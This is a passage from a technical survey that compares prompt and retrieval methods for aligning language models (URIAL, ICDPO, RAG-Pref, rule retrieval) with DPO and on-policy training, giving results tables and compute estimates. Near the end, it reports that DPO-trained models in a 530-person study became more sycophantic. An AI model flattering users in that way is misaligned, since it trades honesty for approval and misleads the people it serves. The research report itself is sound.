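URIAL came close on two of the models Lin and colleagues used, but it was far behind on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice of tuned model. Hua and colleagues report that an untuned Mistral-7B with RIDE beat Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on all three of their benchmarks, but that tuned model was easy to beat. It averaged 6.85 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, while its successor averaged 7.64.

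These gaps reflect everything developers do after pretraining. For Llama 3.1, that includes SFT and DPO on far more data than three examples. The table shows that a 1,000-token prompt can't replace all this training, but it doesn't show how much DPO contributed to the gaps.

### Why decoding settings matter

Some of URIAL's success came from the way the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random that choice is, to 0, so the software always took the most probable token. They also penalised repeated tokens, which stops an untuned model from repeating itself. Zhao and colleagues found that, with these settings, an untuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples. URIAL raised this only to 7.00.

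The untuned model's score depended heavily on the temperature, whereas the tuned model did about equally well at every setting. URIAL was also fairly stable, except when the temperature was 1 and the software could draw any token, however unlikely. If each token has a 1% chance of being bad, a 300-token response has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad token. Tuning apparently makes such tokens less likely, so random draws do less harm.

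A test therefore favours prompting at temperature 0 and tuning at temperature 1. Likewise, a company that wants varied responses has more reason to tune than one that always takes the most probable token.

### Where extra examples stop helping

Modern models can read prompts with hundreds of examples, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether more would help. They drew random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4. First-turn scores on MT-Bench rose until the prompt held 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off. With more than 100, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 levelled off even sooner:

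| Examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Going from 10 examples to 50 takes about five times as much compute to read them and improves the score very little. Selecting examples carefully helped more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, about as much as adding random examples did at best. Some of that gain came from fitting the test, since the same questions were used for selection and scoring, but the example also raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 7.3% to 8.6%.

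The plateau may come later for retrieved examples than for random ones. Random examples mainly teach a general style, which a model can pick up from a handful, while a retrieved example may contain something specific to the query. Either way, RAG-Pref's prompts use 4 or 16 examples, which is within the range where Zhao and colleagues still found gains.

They also tested giving the model answers without their questions, as RAG-Pref does by design. With URIAL's three examples, removing the questions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score only from 6.95 to 6.83. With six examples, removing them lowered the score from 7.81 to 6.98, and attaching each answer to the wrong question lowered it to 2.13. RAG-Pref might therefore improve if it stored each question with its answer, though this would make the prompt longer.

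### The same examples in a prompt or in SFT

Zhao and colleagues then used the same SkillMix data for prompting and for SFT, which is close to comparing DPO with retrieval. SFT used as few as 3 examples and as many as 4,000. The prompts could hold only about 50 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 for Llama-3.1-8B.

On first turns, prompting with examples and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) performed roughly equally when data was scarce. Mistral did equally well with either method up to 50 examples, after which SFT kept improving. Llama did better with prompting when given 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompt.

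SFT clearly outperformed prompting on second turns. With more data, SFT's scores rose, while prompting's scores fell and eventually dropped below the untuned model's. Every example showed one question and one answer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompted model copied this pattern too closely. The SFT models saw the same single exchanges, but what they learned still carried over to follow-up questions.

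When Zhao and colleagues added three examples with a follow-up question and answer to URIAL's prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, still below the official tuned model's 7.73. A company with a chat assistant should therefore store whole conversations as well as single replies.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of the untuned model over 25 responses. URIAL changed the probabilities considerably for the first few tokens and hardly at all after that. SFT changed them throughout the response, even with only three examples. This may help explain why weights and prompts generalise differently, and why RAG-Pref had such a large effect on refusals, which often depend on how a response begins.

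DPO also changes the weights, so it might share SFT's advantage in longer conversations. But these experiments included no dispreferred responses, so they can't show whether it does. Halloran's MT-Bench averages for DPO and RAG-Pref were nearly equal when both started from an SFT model, which suggests that the second-turn problem is smaller once a model has learned to hold a conversation.

### Adding examples to a tuned model

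Prompt examples can make a tuned model worse. URIAL lowered the average MT-Bench score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 7.55 to 7.21. The second-turn score fell most, from 7.18 to 6.48. URIAL's written instruction alone gave an average of 7.48, so the examples caused most of the drop. Random SkillMix examples also lowered the scores slightly.

RAG-Pref did improve Halloran's DPO model, but its examples were chosen for each query, included dispreferred ones and came from the model's own training data. That model was also much weaker (6.00 on MT-Bench), so it had more room to improve. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. A company that already has a well-tuned model shouldn't assume that retrieval will improve it.

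### In-Context DPO

Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, compared retrieval directly with DPO. Their method, ICDPO, uses DPO's formula for the reward without any training. It replaces the ideal model in that formula with the ordinary model after it has read some good examples $d$, and uses the same model without examples as the reference:

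$$S(d, x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid d, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

As in DPO's loss, the partition function cancels in the comparison. The model reads two examples, writes three responses and returns the one with the highest $S$.

Suppose the support assistant has generated two candidate responses, with invented numbers for illustration. The steps for cancelling have a log-probability of $-40$ with the examples and $-48$ without them, so they score 8. The discount offer has $-36$ with the examples and $-37$ without them, so it scores 1. The discount offer is more probable with or without the examples, but the method returns the steps because the examples raised their log-probability more.

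Like OPAD, the method assumes that whatever the added text makes more likely is what people prefer.

A stronger version of ICDPO replaces the reference with the model after it has read dispreferred examples and an instruction to be offensive and misleading. Song and colleagues also built a retriever that finds 20 candidates by keyword and then selects the closest by embedding. They tested three untuned models on HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the responses with a separate reward model:

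| Method | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.7 | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO | 43.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| Random examples, no scoring | 18.1 | 57.0 | 63.7 |
| Random examples, ICDPO | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| Retrieved examples, ICDPO | 50.2 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
| Retrieved examples, stronger ICDPO | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |

DPO beat ICDPO on every model when the examples were random. Retrieval reversed the result on LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B and produced a tie on Llama-2-7B, and the stronger version beat DPO on all three. These results are better evidence for searching by similarity than those of the earlier contrastive-prompt study, which found no significant benefit. Retrieval added 24.7 points for LLaMA-7B but only 2.1 for Mistral-7B, so retrieval may matter less for better models. A simple search may also be enough. In *ICDPO* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Mistral-7B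 scored 73.1 with keyword search alone, which was higher than its score with the two-stage retriever.

Using dispreferred text in the stronger version added 1.3 to 2.7 points to the results from retrieval. This supports RAG-Pref's use of contrast, although the changed instruction may account for some of the gain.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with fine-tuning "may not be entirely fair". ICDPO chose from three responses, while the DPO model presumably gave one. The example answers came from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already tuned with RLHF. When Song and colleagues used HH-RLHF's own answers as random examples instead, ICDPO's scores fell below zero on all three models. A company without a source of good responses couldn't expect results like those in the table.

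ICDPO also uses more compute per query than RAG-Pref. At the experiment's maximum lengths, a query and one response total 448 tokens. The stronger version of ICDPO processes about 3,200, because it reads two sets of examples, writes three responses and then scores them again. That is about 2,750 extra tokens, so DPO would make up for its training compute after little more than a third as many responses as it needs against retrieval that adds 1,000 tokens. Song and colleagues suggest fixed examples that a server can cache, but this gives up the benefit of retrieval.

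### A compiled prompt against DPO

*Towards Spec Learning*, from June 2026, compares DPO with a fixed prompt that contains rules instead of examples. A language model reads 20 preference pairs and proposes rules that explain the choices. Software merges similar rules and tests them on other pairs, and a second model writes the best rules into a prompt of 150 to 300 words. The DPO model was trained on 1,000 pairs. Both methods started from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, which had already been tuned.

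A language model judged responses to about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. These are some of the win rates:

| Dataset | Prompt against original model | DPO against original model | Prompt against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Secure code | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| General helpfulness | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Average of all seven | 70% | 71% | 75% |

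The prompt beat DPO on every dataset when the judge compared them directly, which is hard to reconcile with the two doing equally well on average against the original model. On technical questions, the first two columns imply, under the Bradley-Terry model, that the prompt would beat DPO about 44% of the time, but it won 83%. On 13–25% of questions, the judge's three verdicts were also inconsistent with any ranking. The prompt's 75% average against DPO is therefore weak evidence that it was better, although it clearly improved the original model on most datasets.

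The exception was general helpfulness, where the prompt barely improved on the original model while DPO won 70% of comparisons. According to the paper, this is because preferences about arbitrary requests don't fit into a few rules. Retrieval might work better, since it can supply different examples for different requests.

Using more pairs didn't improve the prompt's win rate. In a separate test with another judge, its average win rate against DPO was 64% with 10 pairs, 65% with 20 and 62% with 50. Style again made a large difference. On five of the datasets, the same kind of rules won 70% of comparisons when written as flowing prose but only 47% as a numbered list.

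DPO may also have been undertrained, since the paper tested only one short training recipe. A further test could give the same Qwen model examples retrieved for each query from the 1,000 pairs used for DPO. This would show whether retrieval closes the gap on general helpfulness, and whether searching is worth the extra computation in the narrower domains where 20 pairs were enough.

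## Experiments on fixed and freshly sampled training data

All the DPO models compared with retrieval and prompting so far learned from preference pairs fixed before training. DPO usually does better if the model keeps writing new responses during training and a reward model or checking program labels them. In the clearest recent comparison, sampling new responses added 5 points in mathematics and 23 on a chat benchmark. It also makes training several times as expensive, which raises DPO's break-even volume against retrieval. Fixed pairs are sometimes just as good, particularly in a weak model's first round of training.

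### How a model outgrows its data

Suppose the support assistant answers the cancellation question in one of three ways, and the only stored pair prefers the steps to the discount offer. With invented numbers, training could produce either of these models:

| Response | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for cancelling | 49% | 90% | 9% |
| Discount offer | 49% | 10% | 1% |
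| Made-up phone number | 2% | 0% | 90% |

Both models are nine times as likely to write the steps as the discount, so they have the same DPO loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, that loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.59. The two stored responses made up 98% of the model's output before training, but they make up only 10% of model B's output. No training pair marks the phone number as a bad answer.

Fresh sampling can correct model B only if the responses to a single prompt include both the steps and the phone number. That happens 16% of the time with two responses per prompt, 38% with five and 78% with 16.

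Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used a more extreme version of this example, in which the third response starts with zero probability. They proved that every solution PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has further solutions that PPO's KL penalty would rule out.

A real network can't move probability freely, so whether it ends up like model A or model B depends on how training generalises. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports such a failure in a model that has to write audio settings in a strict format. The model broke the format after offline DPO with a low $\beta$, but kept to it every time after group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), even without a KL penalty. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that favours responses scoring above the average of a freshly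 sampled group. However, its reward in this experiment included an explicit penalty for format errors, which may explain part of the difference.

### The 2024 comparisons

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models with 770 million parameters on fixed and freshly sampled responses. Both kinds of training used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. A model with 11 billion parameters provided the preference labels in place of human labellers. Offline training used these labels directly. On-policy training used them to build a preference model, which then judged the fresh responses, so it received no extra labels from the large model.

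On-policy training still outperformed offline training on all four tasks when the trained models had moved equally far from the SFT model. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for on-policy training, which should have favoured the offline runs. But they didn't hold computation equal between the two methods.

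To find the cause, they first tested coverage by saving every pair from an on-policy run, shuffling them and training offline on them. This helped little except on general chat, although light shuffling did no harm. They then tested quality by building pairs from the finished on-policy model's responses, but training on these barely improved the SFT model. Taking at least one response in each pair from the SFT model itself helped most. Early in training, a model seems to need comparisons that involve what it currently writes, and excellent responses from a very different model don't provide them.

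Xu and colleagues tested DPO on a safety dataset with Llama-2-7B:

| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| General SFT only | 41.6% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 55.4% |
| The same, after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe | 95.8% |
| DPO on fresh responses, one round | 86.7% |
| DPO on fresh responses, two rounds | 99.7% |
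| PPO | 99.5% |

Cleaning the fixed pairs achieved most of what fresh responses did. Neither version of DPO matched PPO on helpfulness.

DPO did much worse in their programming experiments. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the competition problems in CodeContests after SFT, none after offline DPO, 3.2% after DPO with fresh responses and 22.4% after PPO. The offline model wrote meaningless code, so that run had evidently collapsed. On another programming benchmark, where fresh responses also failed to help DPO, Xu and colleagues used a stored solution whenever the model couldn't write a correct program. Many of the supposedly fresh pairs may therefore have contained a response the model would never have written.

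### Refreshing the responses less often

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a refresh every $s$ updates, for several values of $s$. A program checked the mathematics answers and a reward model scored the chat responses. GPT-4o judged the final chat results:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
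| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | n/a | n/a |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | n/a | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update. Chat needed more frequent refreshes, and training was unstable at $s = 100$ with the settings used.

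The gap in the chat experiments may overstate the disadvantage of fixed data. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts, so a full pass took 32 updates, and training lasted up to 1,500. The offline model could therefore train on the same responses about 47 times, while the others trained on new ones. Choosing the best checkpoint limited the harm from this repetition, but a larger fixed dataset might have narrowed the gap. The mathematics runs drew on about 260,000 problems, and the gap there was much smaller.

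Training on freshly sampled responses didn't prevent the loss of skills outside the training task. On-policy DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together gave scores of 57.3% in mathematics and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

### When fixed data is good enough

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, found that the answer depends on the model. They compared UltraFeedback's stored responses with fresh ones and had the same small model label both. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

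| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama did better with freshly sampled responses than with fixed ones from the first round, and it reached 44.5% after two rounds of fresh responses. Zephyr gained more from fixed responses in the first round and from fresh ones in the second. With the order reversed, it reached only about 22%. Phi-2 changed too little for its results to be very informative.

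Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs good ones to refine its behaviour. A weak model's own samples may not include an answer worth learning from. The Llama model had already been through its developer's full post-training, while Zephyr had only been through SFT. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a commercial model trained in the same order, with offline DPO first and then two rounds using 16 fresh responses per prompt.

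Experiments on mathematics gave similar results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that, for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, on-policy reinforcement learning used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods and did slightly worse. At 1.5 billion parameters, on-policy reinforcement learning scored 58.0% on school mathematics, against 54.4% for SFT and 49.8% for offline DPO. The paper attributes this reversal to the larger model writing enough correct solutions to learn from.

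The number of samples a developer can score also matters. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures. With 100 scored samples, training on fixed data and on freshly sampled data worked about equally well. With 1,000, training on fresh data reached an average of 0.708 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while training on fixed data stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. That result comes from a single protein.

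A company can also sample responses from its own model once and then train offline on them. *OffSeeker* (2026) used about 21,000 pairs to train a model for long research tasks this way, and argues that such models don't need on-policy reinforcement learning. *CroCo* (2026) compared training on a model's own responses with training on another model's. EuroLLM-9B won in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own responses, but training it on responses from the smaller aya-3B never added more than 1.7 points and often added nothing. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, although the smaller model's responses may well have been worse too.

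For a support assistant, fixed pairs are probably adequate for a first round of training, or for a clear rule such as refusing certain requests, if the labels are clean. They are less suitable for mathematics and for long training on a small set of prompts.

### Quality, coverage or algorithm

These studies conflict less if a useful pair must contain a good response and the model must be able to write something like it. Zephyr's own samples were probably not good enough. The pairs that Tang and colleagues built from their best model contained good responses, but these were too far from what the SFT model wrote. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports the need for good responses. Improving the preferred responses consistently raised performance, while changing the dispreferred ones made little difference.

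Coverage also affects what DPO learns because DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose labellers choose response A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two results imply that A beats C with odds of 81 to 1. No set of rewards fits all three results, so DPO settles on a compromise that depends on which comparisons are most common in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that this dependence remains even with unlimited data.

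*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which on-policy DPO beat offline DPO. But it also derives a way to choose responses before training and proves that it converges in two rounds, so coverage may not require constant resampling.

The algorithm seems to matter least. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests with fresh responses, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on two of the three benchmarks above and lower on the third. DPO should have stayed behind if the loss itself were the main problem, as the objection by Ji and colleagues might suggest. Xu and colleagues' programming results are the main evidence against this conclusion.

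### The price of fresh responses

Fresh responses have no labels, so someone has to supply a reward model or a judge. People could label the responses instead, but they would have to do so in every round.

The earlier operation counts give a rough price. Suppose a model with $N$ weights writes $K$ responses to each prompt, a reward model of the same size scores them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. Ignoring the prompts, the cost for each token of response length is

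$$\underbrace{2KN}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{2KN}_{\text{scoring}} + \underbrace{16N}_{\text{training}}.$$

Training on ready-made pairs uses only the compute in the last term. Sampling five responses per prompt makes the total 2.25 times as high, and sampling 16 makes it five times as high. In the earlier estimate, one epoch on 60,000 pairs broke even with retrieval after about 144,000 responses. With fresh data, the break-even point rises to about 324,000 responses for five samples per prompt and 720,000 for 16, excluding the compute used to train the reward model.

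Sampling new responses can increase GPU-hours more than it increases the number of operations, because generation uses GPUs inefficiently. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a method, DMAPO, that used 6.4 GPU-hours to write responses, 6.8 to score them and 0.6 to train. The total of 13.8 is almost seven times the 2.0 hours that DPO took on 10,000 ready-made pairs. Scoring takes more GPU time than usual because DMAPO uses several evaluators, but a developer can reuse the resulting pairs for other training runs on the same model.

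Semi-online training saves time because the GPUs that generate responses can run in parallel with those that train the model, without waiting for each update. It doesn't reduce the number of responses generated. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and eight for generation on each task.

### DOTA: fresh responses to fewer questions

*OPTune* (2024) reduced the cost by writing new responses only for selected prompts and reusing good old ones for the rest. Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment (DOTA), which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, decides which questions are worth answering before the model answers them:

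1. The model writes response pairs for a random 3% of the questions. These pairs train an encoder to place each question near the pair it produces.
2. The software uses the encoder to sort all the questions into clusters, about 125 for one dataset.
3. It repeatedly picks a cluster, has the model answer some of its questions, and scores the resulting pairs. It favours clusters with high scores but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
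4. Once it has pairs for 30% of the questions, DPO trains on them. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.

The score is called preference perplexity:

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The score is the log-probability of the dispreferred response minus that of the preferred one, so it needs no reference model. Zhang and colleagues justify it as an estimate of how strongly a pair would change the weights, but the gradient depends on how quickly this difference changes with the weights, not on how large it is. The score also depends on the lengths of the responses. If both average a log-probability of $-1$ per token, a pair with a preferred response of 400 tokens and a dispreferred one of 200 scores 200, and swapping the lengths gives $-200$. Given these problems, the case for DOTA depends on its results rather than on the justification for its score.

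These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with computation in units of $10^{18}$ operations:

| Training data | Computation | Average, nine objective tests | Average, four open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |
| Random 30% | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| 30% chosen by DOTA | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |

DOTA cut total computation, not just generation, by a factor of 3.3. The saving comes from using 30% of the questions, as the random selection shows. DOTA's contribution was to keep the scores from falling. Taking equal numbers of questions from every cluster gave only 39.65 on the objective tests, so the scores held up mainly because of how DOTA chose clusters. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may fail on questions very unlike the 3% used to train the encoder.

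The comparison is with full on-policy training, not with offline DPO. A version that answered every question but trained on only 30% of the pairs used 10.80 units. This implies that training accounts for about 12.9 of the 19.80 units, and generation and scoring for most of the rest. If each of the three rounds made one pass through the data, a single offline pass over existing pairs for the same questions would take about 4.3 units. By that estimate, DOTA makes fresh responses practical but still uses about 40% more units than training once on a fixed dataset.

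## Studies of many users, changing rules and deployment limits

Most experiments so far have used a single, fixed set of preferences for all users. Retrieval has an advantage when a user has supplied little data, when rules change often, or when the company can't access the model's weights. Differences in taste alone are a weaker reason to choose retrieval. In a test with 530 people, one DPO model trained on everybody's ratings gave about three-quarters of the benefit of a personalised one.

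### A personal history or a personal adapter

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, used LaMP, a benchmark of seven tasks in which every test case comes with one user's past documents. In one task, the model writes a subject line for an email, given examples of that person's earlier emails and subject lines. The model was FlanT5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights. Their retrieval system put four documents from the user's history in the prompt. For the tuned version, they trained a separate set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, on each user's documents alone.

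Retrieval improved results by 14.92% on average, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. These are the best scores for each method on four of the tasks. ROUGE-L measures how closely the output matches the user's own text, and a perfect match scores 1.

| Task | Original model | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing citations, accuracy | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
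| News headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.187 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-L | 0.428 | 0.429 | 0.433 | 0.431 |
| Email subjects, ROUGE-L | 0.319 | 0.326 | 0.418 | 0.422 |

This is only indirect evidence about DPO, because the adapters learned by supervised training, with no dispreferred responses. The citation task also put the adapters at a disadvantage, because they were trained to write abstracts from titles but tested on choosing between two possible citations.

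In five of the seven tasks, adapters tended to help more when the user had a longer history. Retrieval tended to help less as the history grew, which Salemi and Zamani attribute to the difficulty of finding the right documents in a larger collection. Retrieval therefore suits a new user better.

The experiments produced 37,560 adapters, which filled about 18 terabytes. They took over 10,000 GPU-hours in total, or roughly 16 minutes per adapter. The smallest adapters were 55 megabytes each, so a million users would need 55 terabytes, compared with 45,000 terabytes if each user had a full copy of the model.

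One person's queries also have to cover the cost of training a personal adapter. Suppose a user has supplied 100 preference pairs of 600 tokens, and the company trains on them for three epochs with LoRA. Compared with retrieval that adds 1,000 tokens per query, training breaks even after about 540 responses, or more than three months at five questions a day. A shared model can learn from a small fraction of the users and then serve all of them, so it breaks even much sooner.

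### Adding DPO to personal adapters

Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, did use DPO. Their method, CoPe, has four steps:

1. Train the model on other users' data, so that it learns the task.
2. Train an adapter on the user's own documents with SFT.
3. Sample three responses to each of the user's past queries and pick the one least typical of the user. Run DPO with that response as dispreferred and the user's real text as preferred.
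4. When answering, choose the token with the highest value of $\log \pi_{\text{user}} - \alpha \log \pi_{\text{task}}$, where $\pi_{\text{task}}$ is the model from step 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.3. Tokens less than a tenth as likely as the personal model's favourite are excluded.

Step 4 uses a version of the log-ratio in DPO's loss. It favours words that this user is more likely to write than other people are. These are the ROUGE-L scores for Mistral-7B:

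| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Headlines | Scholarly titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.186 | 0.126 | 0.105 | 0.324 |
| Retrieval on the original model | 0.205 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.347 |
| Step 1 only | 0.204 | 0.122 | 0.179 | 0.456 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.182 | 0.454 |
| All four steps | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.461 |

Tuning beat retrieval on every task, but for headlines and titles nearly all of the gain came from step 1, which used no data from the user. Retrieval was tested without step 1, so a fairer test would have added retrieval to the model from that step.

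Without step 4, DPO raised the score for abstracts only slightly, from 0.218 to 0.230, and the score for headlines by 0.001. Step 4 runs two models for every token, so a company that wants the full gain pays more for each response.

The choice of users explains part of the conflict with Salemi and Zamani's results. Bu and colleagues tested only the 100 people with the longest histories, who have the most to gain from an adapter. This followed *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), which also selected the most active users.

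DPO might also have done better than the supervised training Salemi and Zamani used. In *GRAVITY* (2025), which trained a model on users' interests, values and personality traits, DPO captured fine-grained preferences better than SFT did. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) added short descriptions of users, called personas, to preference data, and DPO on this data personalised responses better than SFT or a few examples in the prompt. Jin (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, argues that the choice of preference pairs can determine whether DPO moves a model towards a user's tastes or away from them.

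### A test with 530 people

LaMP scores measure how well a model imitates someone's writing, which isn't the same as giving that person a response they like. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked people directly. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct;
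- the same model after DPO on pooled ratings from the earlier study;
- the same model after personalised DPO;
- a Llama model with a profile of the user in its prompt.

Personalised DPO puts ten learned vectors before each prompt, and the model processes them as if they were tokens. Each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of a set that all users share, so the company stores only the mixing weights for each user. The loss combines a DPO loss computed with the user's vectors and another computed with a generic set, which is also used for new users.

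| Model | Favourite after the first response | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | n/a |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The profile averaged 175 or 581 tokens, depending on the version, but it made the model less popular. Much of this drop was due to response length, because the prompted models wrote the shortest responses and people preferred longer ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, personalised DPO still had a significant lead over the original model, while pooled DPO's lead shrank more.

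This result counts against profiles rather than retrieval, because the prompts contained demographic details, with or without a summary written by GPT-4o, but no examples chosen for the query. The test still shows that a company shouldn't assume that users with different tastes need different models.

Pooled DPO may still serve people with unusual tastes badly. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* compared DPO with and without personas in the training data. Including personas raised a combined score for quality and personalisation by 13.4 points for personas that suited the preferred responses, and by 23.7 points for those that suited the rejected ones. Ordinary DPO adapted somewhat to common needs, but rarely to uncommon ones.

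Both DPO models in the human test also became more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, with increases of 0.50 and 0.63 points on ten-point scales. People rated responses with these traits more highly, so training on more ratings of this kind would probably strengthen both traits.

### Short summaries in place of preference pairs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, tested preference pairs in the prompt more directly. Each user supplied four or eight pairs, and the simplest method put all of them in the prompt, at a cost of about 3,000 tokens. The alternative was a second model that reads the pairs and writes a short summary of the user's preferences. They trained this summariser as follows:

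1. The summariser writes eight different summaries of one user's pairs.
2. A frozen language model reads each summary, and the software computes the DPO loss on another preference pair from that user.
3. GRPO makes the summaries with the lowest loss more likely.

A useful summary is therefore one that helps the model tell which response the user preferred. The summariser and the model that answered both had 3 billion weights. GPT-4o compared the responses with those of the original model, so 50% means no improvement:

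| Method | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the prompt | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| Summary from the trained summariser | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| All pairs in the prompt, after DPO | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| Trained summariser, after DPO | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

The small model gained little from raw pairs until DPO had trained it to use them, and in role-play the pairs made it worse even after DPO. This supports one explanation for Halloran's results on general questions, that preference training makes a model better at using the examples in its prompt.

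The trained summaries were much shorter, at about 53 tokens for explanations, but brevity alone didn't explain the improvement. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained summariser to be brief, the win rate stayed near 47%.

No method in this comparison searched for the pairs most relevant to a query. A search like this may add little for preferences that apply to every topic, such as how simple an explanation should be.

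### Rules that change

Unlike tastes, laws and company policies exist in writing, and a new version replaces the old one on a fixed date. *Align on the Fly* (2023) tested a store of such rules. Despite its name, the paper's method, On-the-fly Preference Optimization (OPO), involves no training and retrieves rules instead of preference pairs.

The store holds 957,778 rules. Nearly all are Chinese national and local laws, and the rest are moral rules from sources such as school textbooks and professional guidelines. For a legal question, the software looks for a place name, then searches the national laws and that region's laws. This keeps a rule from one province out of answers about another. The model receives the closest rules along with the question.

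Retrieval improved the scores of 13 of 15 models on 1,706 questions related to China's judicial examination. GPT-4's score rose from 57.2% to 62.3%, while Llama-2-7B's fell from 31.5% to 28.4%. All 15 models improved on a second set of 411 legal questions, where GPT-4's score rose from 84.4% to 94.7%. But GPT-4 had written those questions from rules in the retrieval store, so the store always contained the relevant rule. Retrieval was less reliable on basic morality, where six of the 15 models scored worse with it.

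Longer prompts didn't always help. One 70-billion-parameter model scored 86.6% on the second set with up to 200 tokens of rules, 94.2% with 1,000 and 93.4% with 2,000.

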